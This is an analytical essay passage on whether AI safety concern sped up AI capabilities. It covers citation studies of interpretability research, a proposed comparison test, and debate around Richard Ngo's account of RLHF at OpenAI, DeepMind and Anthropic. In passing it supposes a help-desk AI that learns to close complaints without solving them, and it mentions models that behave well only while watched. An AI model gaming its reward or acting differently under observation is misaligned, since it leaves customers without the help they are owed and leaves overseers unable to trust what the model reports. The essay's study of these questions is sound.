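Citations indicate how much attention research receives. ETO found that the average safety article from 2018–2023 had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. A few famous papers can skew an average like this, so Mosbach and colleagues instead calculated the probability that a randomly chosen paper from one group has more citations than one from another group in the same year. In 2023, the probability that an interpretability paper had more citations than a machine translation paper was 57%, a modest advantage.

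Counting all citations equally hides the fact that many are courtesies or background. Using labels from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, Mosbach and colleagues found that other papers cite influential interpretability work mostly as background and less often for its methods. The 50 most cited papers outside interpretability often cited interpretability research, but according to the same labels, 28 of them were not strongly influenced by any of it. But among 456 papers from outside the field that drew heavily on the ten most cited interpretability papers, more than a third proposed a new method.

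Researchers also forget precursors, as with activation patching. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often begin their reading lists on language models in 2021 or 2022, so students who rely on them will tend to cite recent papers for older methods. A very successful method can also lose citations because it becomes so familiar that people stop citing its source, which Merton called "obliteration by incorporation". Someone who trains a chatbot in 2026, for example, may cite only the software they used and not the 2017 paper.

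The most serious problem is that better language models increase both the number of papers and the number of citations. Suppose 50 papers a year deal with preference learning and 60% of them cite the 2017 paper, giving it 30 citations. ChatGPT then makes the subject popular, and the number of papers rises to 1,000. If 60% still cite the 2017 paper, it gets 600 citations, twenty times as many, but it did not cause the increase. If the 2017 paper had never existed, the same 600 papers might have cited Böhm's work on summaries.

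Most of Mosbach and colleagues' respondents also agreed that without findings from interpretability, progress in language processing over the previous five years would have been slower but not impossible. Interpretability researchers rated their field's effect lower than outsiders did, which makes the answers more credible, since people usually have an interest in praising their own field. But the question was about interpretability's effect on language processing, so the answers don't show whether safety concern caused interpretability to grow.

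### A comparison that could test the claim

A better test would compare the three fields with similar ones that received little or no safety money. The researcher would choose a date, such as the publication of the 2017 preference paper or the award of a set of grants, and measure how much each field grew before and after it. The comparison field shows what growth to expect from larger conferences, faster computers and general enthusiasm for AI. The estimated effect is

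effect = (papers after / papers before in the safety-funded field) / (papers after / papers before in the comparison field) − 1

Suppose a safety-funded field grows from 100 papers a year to 400 in four years, while privacy research grows from 100 to 250. The safety-funded field then publishes 150 more papers a year than if it had grown as fast as privacy research, an effect of 60% (4/2.5 − 1). Privacy research grows by about 26% a year in this example, so the acceleration is about two years, the time a field needs to grow by 60% at that rate.

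Privacy is a good field for comparison because it is technical and has its own users in medicine and advertising, and because the EU's 2016 law affected both privacy and explainable AI. Fairness is less suitable for a test of explainable AI, since many people study explanations in order to detect discrimination. Comparing fairness with ETO's safety total would also count some of the same research on both sides, because that total already includes most research on bias.

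The comparison field should also be outside the safety community's influence. Roytburg and Miller examined co-authorship among safety and ethics researchers and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one group. After five steps from co-author to co-author, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% if the labels had been assigned at random.

Their figures show a less clear divide than the schism they describe. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were connected after five steps, a lower share than for pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher. About half of the authors with two or more papers had worked on both subjects or on papers that mixed them. Some influence has probably passed between the groups, and if it helped fairness research grow, the test would underestimate the effect of safety concern.

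The two sides predict different results:

| Measurement | If safety concern drove the growth | If it would have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Growth after the chosen date | Faster than in privacy | About the same as in privacy |
| When any lead over privacy appears | Before ChatGPT | With better models or new products |
| Who publishes the additional papers | First grantees, their students and co-authors | People with no link to the safety community |

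If safety concern mainly changed a field's direction, the field would grow no faster than privacy research, but its mix of topics would change, for example from saliency maps towards circuits.

The 2017 paper provides the most useful date because it came out five years before ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy made the awards from its 2021 call in April 2022, only about seven months before ChatGPT, and a research project often takes longer than that to produce a paper. Any later growth in mechanistic interpretability could have come from the grants, from ChatGPT or from both. In the *Genealogy*'s counts, the subject grew about eightfold between 2022 and 2025, slightly less than safety research as a whole. But the rest of safety research also received safety money, so the comparison doesn't show that the grants had no effect.

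With only three fields to study, chance could easily produce an impressive result. A researcher can guard against this by repeating the calculation for, say, 19 other machine learning topics that had no special funding at the chosen date. If preference learning pulled further ahead than all 19, the probability of that happening by chance would be about 1 in 20. The researcher should also check that the fields were growing at similar rates beforehand. If preference learning was already growing faster than privacy in 2014, a paper from 2017 can't be the reason.

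Nobody appears to have run this test. Mosbach and colleagues came close to one part of it. They compared conference tracks and found that interpretability had grown the fastest of those they examined that had existed since 2020, but they did not relate this growth to grants or separate safety-motivated papers from the rest. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* does compare grants with publications, and concludes that interpretability attracted about 37 times as much attention as its funding would predict. But it counts only $1.04 million in interpretability grants, which is less than Open Philanthropy later gave to Bau and Geiger in just two grants.

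## Researchers' accounts of their motives and of the labs they built

Researchers' accounts are often the only direct evidence of their motives, but the argument over the safety community's influence is mostly about what others would have done without these researchers.

Richard Ngo gives a detailed insider's account in *What just happened?*, which was online by 24 August 2026. He joined DeepMind in 2018, left in 2020 to do conceptual research at Cambridge, and joined OpenAI in 2021. The account is subtitled "Pragmatism and Pessimization", and "pessimization" is his own word for producing the opposite of what one intended. The safety community's declared aim was to advance alignment faster than capabilities. In Ngo's view, its members at three companies advanced capabilities more than alignment, and reassured themselves with arguments about what would have happened otherwise.

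### Ngo's evidence from the three companies

At OpenAI, the case for RLHF became a reason to build larger models. Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Irving told the writer Sebastian Mallaby that his team had struggled to get language models to obey instructions, and then decided to make the models stronger. Amodei later led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips. Ngo understands that Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China, so safety was probably not his only reason.

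In the discussion below the essay, Ngo describes how these justifications depended on each other. Christiano's early theoretical work dealt with alignment directly. He defended RLHF as preparation for more such work, and Amodei defended larger models as preparation for work like RLHF. Someone could therefore train the world's most capable model and present it as a contribution to alignment. Ngo admits that this account is "very stylized", but it explains how a sincere safety motive could end up supporting almost any AI research.

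Ngo's most useful evidence about what would have happened otherwise comes from DeepMind. Shane Legg had given talks about the dangers of AGI before he co-founded the company. By 2018 he had recently set up a technical safety team and a secretive team that was trying to build AGI. Some of Ngo's friends at DeepMind called the second one the "danger team". It trained characters in simulated worlds, because the few people at DeepMind who thought seriously about AGI believed that intelligence would need some kind of body. The company paid little attention to GPT-1 or GPT-2. Then Irving arrived from OpenAI. According to Mallaby, Irving knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. He couldn't tell his new colleagues about them, but he warned that DeepMind was falling behind.

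So DeepMind, a rich and capable laboratory, was concentrating on something else until Irving, who was motivated by safety, pushed it towards language models. It might have turned to them almost as soon without him. OpenAI published GPT-3 in mid-2020, the same year that Irving and Jack Rae began DeepMind's first large language model, and GPT-3 would probably have led DeepMind to build one soon afterwards. But GPT-3 was partly Amodei's work. If neither Irving nor Amodei had been involved, it is much harder to say what would have led DeepMind to language models, or when.

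Some people at DeepMind also argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than the company's usual reinforcement learning. Ngo doubts they meant it, because safety researchers at all three companies built large language models and then applied reinforcement learning to them. This inference is weaker than he suggests, because RLHF took only a small fraction of the computing used to train GPT-3, and a penalty kept the resulting model close to the original. Someone could sincerely fear agents trained from scratch by trial and error and still accept a small amount of reinforcement learning at the end of a language model's training.

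Ngo complains that "alignment" at Anthropic came to include building the product. He also thinks the methods for supervising harder work that were supposed to follow RLHF mostly never arrived. Anthropic instead gave more and more of the checking to AI models, which supplied feedback, wrote tests and helped search for failures. If Ngo is right, safety concern had less lasting influence on the direction of preference learning than the field's founders intended.

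He does credit Anthropic with not releasing its chatbot, Claude, before ChatGPT. A reader had heard the same story from several people, but his public source was an interview with Amodei, and he asked for confirmation from someone with less at stake.

### Memory, inference and public statements

Ngo is most believable when he describes his own mistakes. He found that he had once downvoted a post criticising the community's silence about AI companies, and thinks he did so because he feared alienating OpenAI. He also remembers believing the argument of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that faster progress towards AGI would be safer while computing power was still scarce. Ngo stopped believing this when he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would make computing power less scarce.

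Ngo is less reliable about other people's motives, since he says he does not treat their stated reasons as authoritative and instead infers their motives from their behaviour. In an early version of *What just happened?*, he criticised Amodei for being unwilling to hold back OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which describe how a language model improves with more data, computing power and weights. One reader pointed out that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months, and another had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei had opposed publishing it. Ngo explained that he had no inside information and had based the criticism on Amodei's role as team leader and senior author. He withdrew it, although he suspected that the source was being too kind.

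Mallaby seems to have made a similar mistake in listing Christiano among the supporters of aggressive scaling at OpenAI. Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2. Outsiders can easily assume that a prominent employee agreed with the company's decisions, especially if he never criticised them in public.

The discussion also shifted Ngo's view of how foreseeable the results of RLHF had been. One reader gave evidence that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the dangers of AI, had liked OpenAI's work on the method. Another clarified that Yudkowsky was praising the later paper on summarisation, because its researchers had measured what happens when a model is optimised too hard for a learned reward. Ngo said this moved him somewhat towards seeing RLHF as a reasonable bet that turned out badly.

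Other insiders remember objecting at the time. One, a researcher from OpenAI's reinforcement learning team, wrote that he had told the people involved that WebGPT's supposed benefit for honesty was a poor reason to build it. If he remembers correctly, the argument that Ngo now finds suspicious was already controversial inside the company.

Researchers' public statements can also be misleading, which is a problem for any study that uses them to classify motives. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, who started there in 2018, recalled that the company guided researchers who were asked about existential risk to dismiss it as science-fiction alarmism and talk about health or climate instead. It took months of internal argument to relax this policy. A DeepMind researcher who mentioned only practical benefits in those years may therefore have been following instructions.

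### Sam Marks's defence

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, said in a long reply to *What just happened?* that he would have made the same choices as Christiano. His main scientific argument is that researchers must study simple methods first, because otherwise they can't tell why a complicated one works.

A researcher who cared only about debate would still need a good version of RLHF for comparison. In an invented example, training a language model through debate raises its accuracy on difficult questions from 60% to 77%. But the judges of the debates also supplied thousands of human verdicts, and plain RLHF with the same number of verdicts might have reached 75%. In that case, the debating itself added only two of the 17 percentage points.

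This is a good reason for safety researchers to have built RLHF, but a weaker one for developing it until it was ready for commercial use or for training the largest possible models to try it on. Ngo says he does not want to restrict what researchers study. He objects to judging methods mainly by whether they work in the short term, and would prefer more work like Olah's early research on circuits, which tried to explain something puzzling.

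Marks also wants the benefits counted properly. He agrees that safety research has made AI more profitable and attracted investment, and thinks this is close to unavoidable. But he thinks the present could have been worse. In his view, current models could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't. They write out something like their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. They are also useful for work that computers can't check automatically, including some safety research. Marks credits much of this to the decision to build AI out of language models.

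Ngo answered that such an assessment would require "the kinds of counterfactuals that I don't think we can reliably evaluate". He agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but attributed most of them to luck. He cared more about how far people had been rationalising. He suggested that the community should treat any defence based on a very uncertain counterfactual as a rationalisation, unless the person making it has shown unusual integrity, for example by publicly opposing an employer.

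Another participant replied that if harm is supposed to discredit a way of doing research, the size of the harm has to matter. He preferred a community in which people try to work out what would have happened, even if they sometimes deceive themselves, to one that refuses to listen to them.

Ngo is right that the incentives were bad, because a researcher at OpenAI who concluded that somebody else would do the work could keep an interesting, prestigious and well-paid job. But the belief could still be true, because Christiano's reasons for holding it don't affect whether other companies would have trained chatbots on human preferences in 2023. Ngo also relies on counterfactuals when he says that the community drove an enormous share of progress in capabilities, so his doubts about them weaken his own estimate as much as Christiano's.

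A commenter on an earlier essay by Ngo with the same main title, *What just happened?*, had already offered an explanation of much of the same history that did not rely on self-deception. The commenter suggested that capabilities were easier to advance than alignment, particularly while models were weak, and that anyone who drew attention to the importance of AGI would also inspire some people to race towards it. On this account, the community could have reasoned quite well and still have done more to speed up AI than to make it safe.

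Another reader of that essay asked what the ratio of alignment to capabilities progress would have been if nobody had publicly attempted alignment research. The question is fair because "the opposite of what they wanted" could mean that alignment is worse off than if the community had never existed, or just worse off than if all its members had worked only on alignment. The evidence from the three companies fits the second, weaker claim much better, since it shows talented people working on capabilities who might have done something else.

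### Two defences that pull against each other

People who defended early work on language models often argued that delay would create an "overhang", a stock of unused resources that would allow sudden progress later. For example, chips keep getting cheaper, so if nobody trains large models for several years, the first company to try can scale up quickly. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argues that avoiding RLHF would have had a similar effect, because people would have underestimated language models for longer and progress would have been more abrupt once they noticed their mistake.

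Suppose AI becomes dangerous somewhere between a lower and a higher level of ability:

| | Lower level reached | Higher level reached | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| With early work | 2030 | 2034 | 4 years |
| Without it | 2033 | 2035 | 2 years |

In this invented case, early work brings the higher level forward by a year but gives researchers twice as long to study systems that are nearly dangerous. Christiano expects most of the useful safety work to happen during that period, so he might accept the tradeoff.

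Ngo thinks people used the argument too freely. Someone who wanted to speed up investment, algorithms or public awareness could assume that something else would hold progress back later. Chips were the most plausible constraint, but excitement about AI has also attracted money for chips. He cites an estimate that AI investment accounted for 39% of US real GDP growth in the first nine months of 2025. If early work also increases the supply of chips, the time between the two levels shrinks. Marks, who defends Christiano on most points, agreed that the overhang arguments looked bad or half-baked in retrospect.

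The overhang defence also implies that RLHF had a causal effect, since it could reduce an overhang only if it led companies and the public to act differently sooner than they otherwise would have. That is in tension with the defence that others would soon have developed RLHF anyway. Christiano can hold both views if the acceleration was short, but then the benefit from a smaller overhang was small too, so a defender can't claim that early RLHF brought a large benefit and did negligible harm.

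### Restraint and the belief that someone else will do it

Ngo calls the underlying mistake "jumping down the slippery slope". People decide that an outcome is inevitable, conclude that it doesn't matter whether they contribute, and then help bring it about. He promised another essay on the belief that "someone else will do it".

His best example is from 2022, when safety-motivated people were deeply involved in ChatGPT at OpenAI, Sparrow at DeepMind and Claude at Anthropic. A member of any of these teams could truthfully have said that another company would have a similar chatbot within months. This reasoning fails when all three teams use it, because each is counting on the others. Google's LaMDA, which didn't use RLHF, is the main reason to think somebody outside this group would have released a good chatbot fairly soon.

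Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, replied that people get almost no credit for holding back. At a retreat in early 2023, his group discussed how language models were limited by having no scratchpad for working through problems, and how software built around a model could make it a better agent. They thought these were easy ways to improve capabilities, so they wrote nothing about them and worked on other things. Kulveit believes that if they had pursued the ideas, the group might have grown and its members might have become richer and better known. Instead, the group had trouble keeping staff and raising money until 2026.

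He also pointed out that the people Ngo praises for integrity are often well known because they once worked at a leading company. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, won attention for his warnings as a former OpenAI researcher. Someone wise enough never to join would have had a much smaller audience. Ngo accepted that this applied to him too and that readers should therefore be more sceptical of his advice.

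People who published RLHF research left papers, products and interviews, whereas people who withheld an idea usually left no record. This affects who gets praised, and it also means that a history based on testimony will overrepresent people who sped up AI development relative to those who tried not to.

The few known cases of restraint show what happened when a safety-motivated person did not act. Ngo says the pseudonymous researcher Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting more than a year before it became mainstream. The technique improves a language model's answers by having it write out intermediate steps. As Ngo understands it, Janus avoided publicising it for fear of speeding up AI. The OpenAI researcher who had objected to WebGPT said he had also pressed EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, not to publicise the technique. He was no longer sure this had made any difference.

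Some people who knew about chain-of-thought prompting kept quiet about it, but it became standard anyway after researchers at Google published a paper on it in 2022. Their silence therefore delayed its spread by perhaps a year or so, and possibly by much less. This is only one case, and the technique was easy to rediscover, since anyone with access to a good model could try it in an afternoon. RLHF needed a team, paid judges and months of engineering, so others could well have taken longer to develop it independently.

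One reader proposed a way to collect more such cases. Researchers could publish a cryptographic hash of each idea they withhold, a short code that reveals nothing about the text but lets its author prove later what the text was. They would reveal the idea once somebody else had published it, and the time between the hash and that publication would measure how long a replacement took. Another reader had considered doing this but decided it was too much trouble, because proving that you had a good version of an idea takes a lot of writing and perhaps experiments.

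### From methods to whole companies

The charge that Christiano took more seriously, about training language models at all, concerns the companies that built the models rather than a single method. Hao takes the strongest position on those companies. In a passage from her book *Empire of AI*, quoted in *What just happened?*, she writes that the huge cost of today's models, and the race to build them, "could only ever have arisen" from OpenAI. She cites its billionaire founders, its ideology, and Altman's ambition, contacts and talent for raising money.

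Ngo replies that Hao doesn't take Moore's law seriously enough. This is the long-running trend for chips to become more powerful at a given price. Sooner or later, an ordinary research budget would have paid for the same experiments. If the price of computing halves every T years, a company that will spend only part of what OpenAI spent has to wait

delay = T × log₂(OpenAI's spending / the company's budget)

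Suppose T is 2.5 years. A company willing to spend half as much as OpenAI waits 2.5 years, and one willing to spend a tenth as much waits 8.3 years. Better algorithms shorten the wait. If each year they halve the amount of computing needed, costs halve 1.4 times a year, and the company willing to spend a tenth as much waits about 2.4 years.

Ngo's objection therefore refutes Hao's claim that large models could have come from nowhere else, but it is consistent with a delay of several years. The length of that delay depends on how bold other companies would have been. Google could have trained a model like GPT-3 at the same time, since it had more money than OpenAI and had invented the transformer, but it lacked the conviction that the result would be worth the cost. Irving's experience at DeepMind, which Google's parent company owned, suggests that this conviction was rare.

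Even if Hao were right about OpenAI, safety concern would not deserve all the credit or blame. Altman's fundraising and the founders' wish to compete with Google could have produced a similar company without that concern. But Elon Musk, who had funded the first large round of safety grants, co-founded OpenAI, so it's hard to imagine the company starting in the same form if nobody had worried about AI.

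*Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a 2026 reply to Ngo, doubts that safety-motivated people ever had the control he attributes to them. It lists struggles at OpenAI, including Musk's departure, Amodei's departure, the failed attempt to dismiss Altman and the closure of a large alignment team. It counts only two wins for the safety side, Musk's departure and the later campaign to stop OpenAI becoming a fully commercial company, which had help from former employees, Nobel laureates and the attorneys general of two states.

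According to the same essay, other companies caught up quickly. On a capabilities index from the research group Epoch AI, Meta's Llama 3.1 was one point behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in July 2024. A year later, Grok 4, from Musk's company xAI, matched OpenAI's o3. Meta's case is particularly relevant because LeCun, who co-founded its AI research group, never accepted the safety community's arguments. But these companies were following an approach that others had already shown to be profitable. Their progress is strong evidence that large language models no longer depend on the safety community, but it can't show that Meta would have trained one in 2020.

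### A world where nobody worried

The largest change to history would be one in which nobody took the dangers of AGI seriously and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never existed. Google, Microsoft and several Chinese companies would still have been working on translation, search and image recognition. They might have sold modest language models as another cloud service. Customers who disliked the output could have blocked offensive words, which is much cheaper than collecting thousands of human preferences.

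Progress would have been slower at first. Eventually somebody would have noticed that larger models worked much better, and by then chips would have been cheaper, so companies could have scaled up faster than they did. They would have reached advanced AI later, but with almost no research on how to control it. On this account, the safety community sped up the arrival of language models and also produced most of the research on their dangers.

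There are good reasons to doubt so large a difference, starting with the fact that the wish to build thinking machines is much older than the safety community. By 1997, IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, and writers such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil were predicting human-level machines. Someone who gives these influences a lot of weight might think AI would be only six months or a year behind where it is now. The larger estimate also depends on several things having gone differently at once, because removing a few writers on AI risk would not necessarily have removed Hassabis's ambition to build AGI.

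A technology doesn't always advance as soon as it can. Construction of nuclear power stations slowed sharply in many countries after the 1970s, even though engineers knew how to build them. Language models might have stayed a minor product for years if no large company had made them a priority.

Preference learning probably would have developed even without safety concern. Suppose a telephone company rewards an automated help desk for every complaint it closes, and the system learns to close complaints without solving them. The company loses customers and soon has a commercial reason to ask people which replies are good. Engineers could arrive at a reward model this way without having read about catastrophe. They would have had much less reason to work on debate, or on detecting a model that behaves well only while people are watching, until such problems cost them money.

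### What each witness was placed to know

| Witness | Well placed to know | Poorly placed to know | Possible bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Why he worked on RLHF and how the project developed | How soon others would have done it | Defending his past work |
| Ngo | How colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI argued | Private motives, and Anthropic from the inside | Wants researchers to abandon the current approach |
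| Marks | Alignment work at Anthropic in 2026 | Decisions at OpenAI in 2017–2020 | Leads the kind of work under attack |
| Kulveit | What his group decided not to publish | Whether publishing would have mattered | Benefits if funders reward restraint |
| Hassabis | What DeepMind expected of RLHF | What other companies would have tried | Runs a competitor of OpenAI |

Christiano's account deserves the most weight on the early history of RLHF, because he gives dates, names colleagues and reports failures such as the 2017 prototype. His guess that he brought powerful AI forward by only a few days is much less reliable. He makes it in a footnote, where he also places himself among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, though not among the top ten. He added the footnote long after publishing the essay, because readers had interpreted the essay in very different ways. Ngo gives him some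 credit for writing a retrospective at all, but complains that the original version did not even mention ChatGPT.

Researchers who were not motivated by safety recorded their reasons mainly in their papers. Knox and Stone, Akrour's group and Szegedy's team wrote theirs before anyone was competing for credit for ChatGPT, which makes their papers better evidence of motive than most recollections from the 2020s. Papers are also biased, because researchers tend to give reasons that reviewers will accept. But there is little sign that these researchers were hiding a fear of catastrophe, and they could certainly see other reasons to study their subjects.

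Unlike these researchers, Hassabis was in a position to know whether a company would spend millions of dollars on their ideas. He founded DeepMind with Legg, so he is not a complete outsider, but his doubts about Sparrow are harder to dismiss than either side's later estimates because admitting to them does not make him look especially good.
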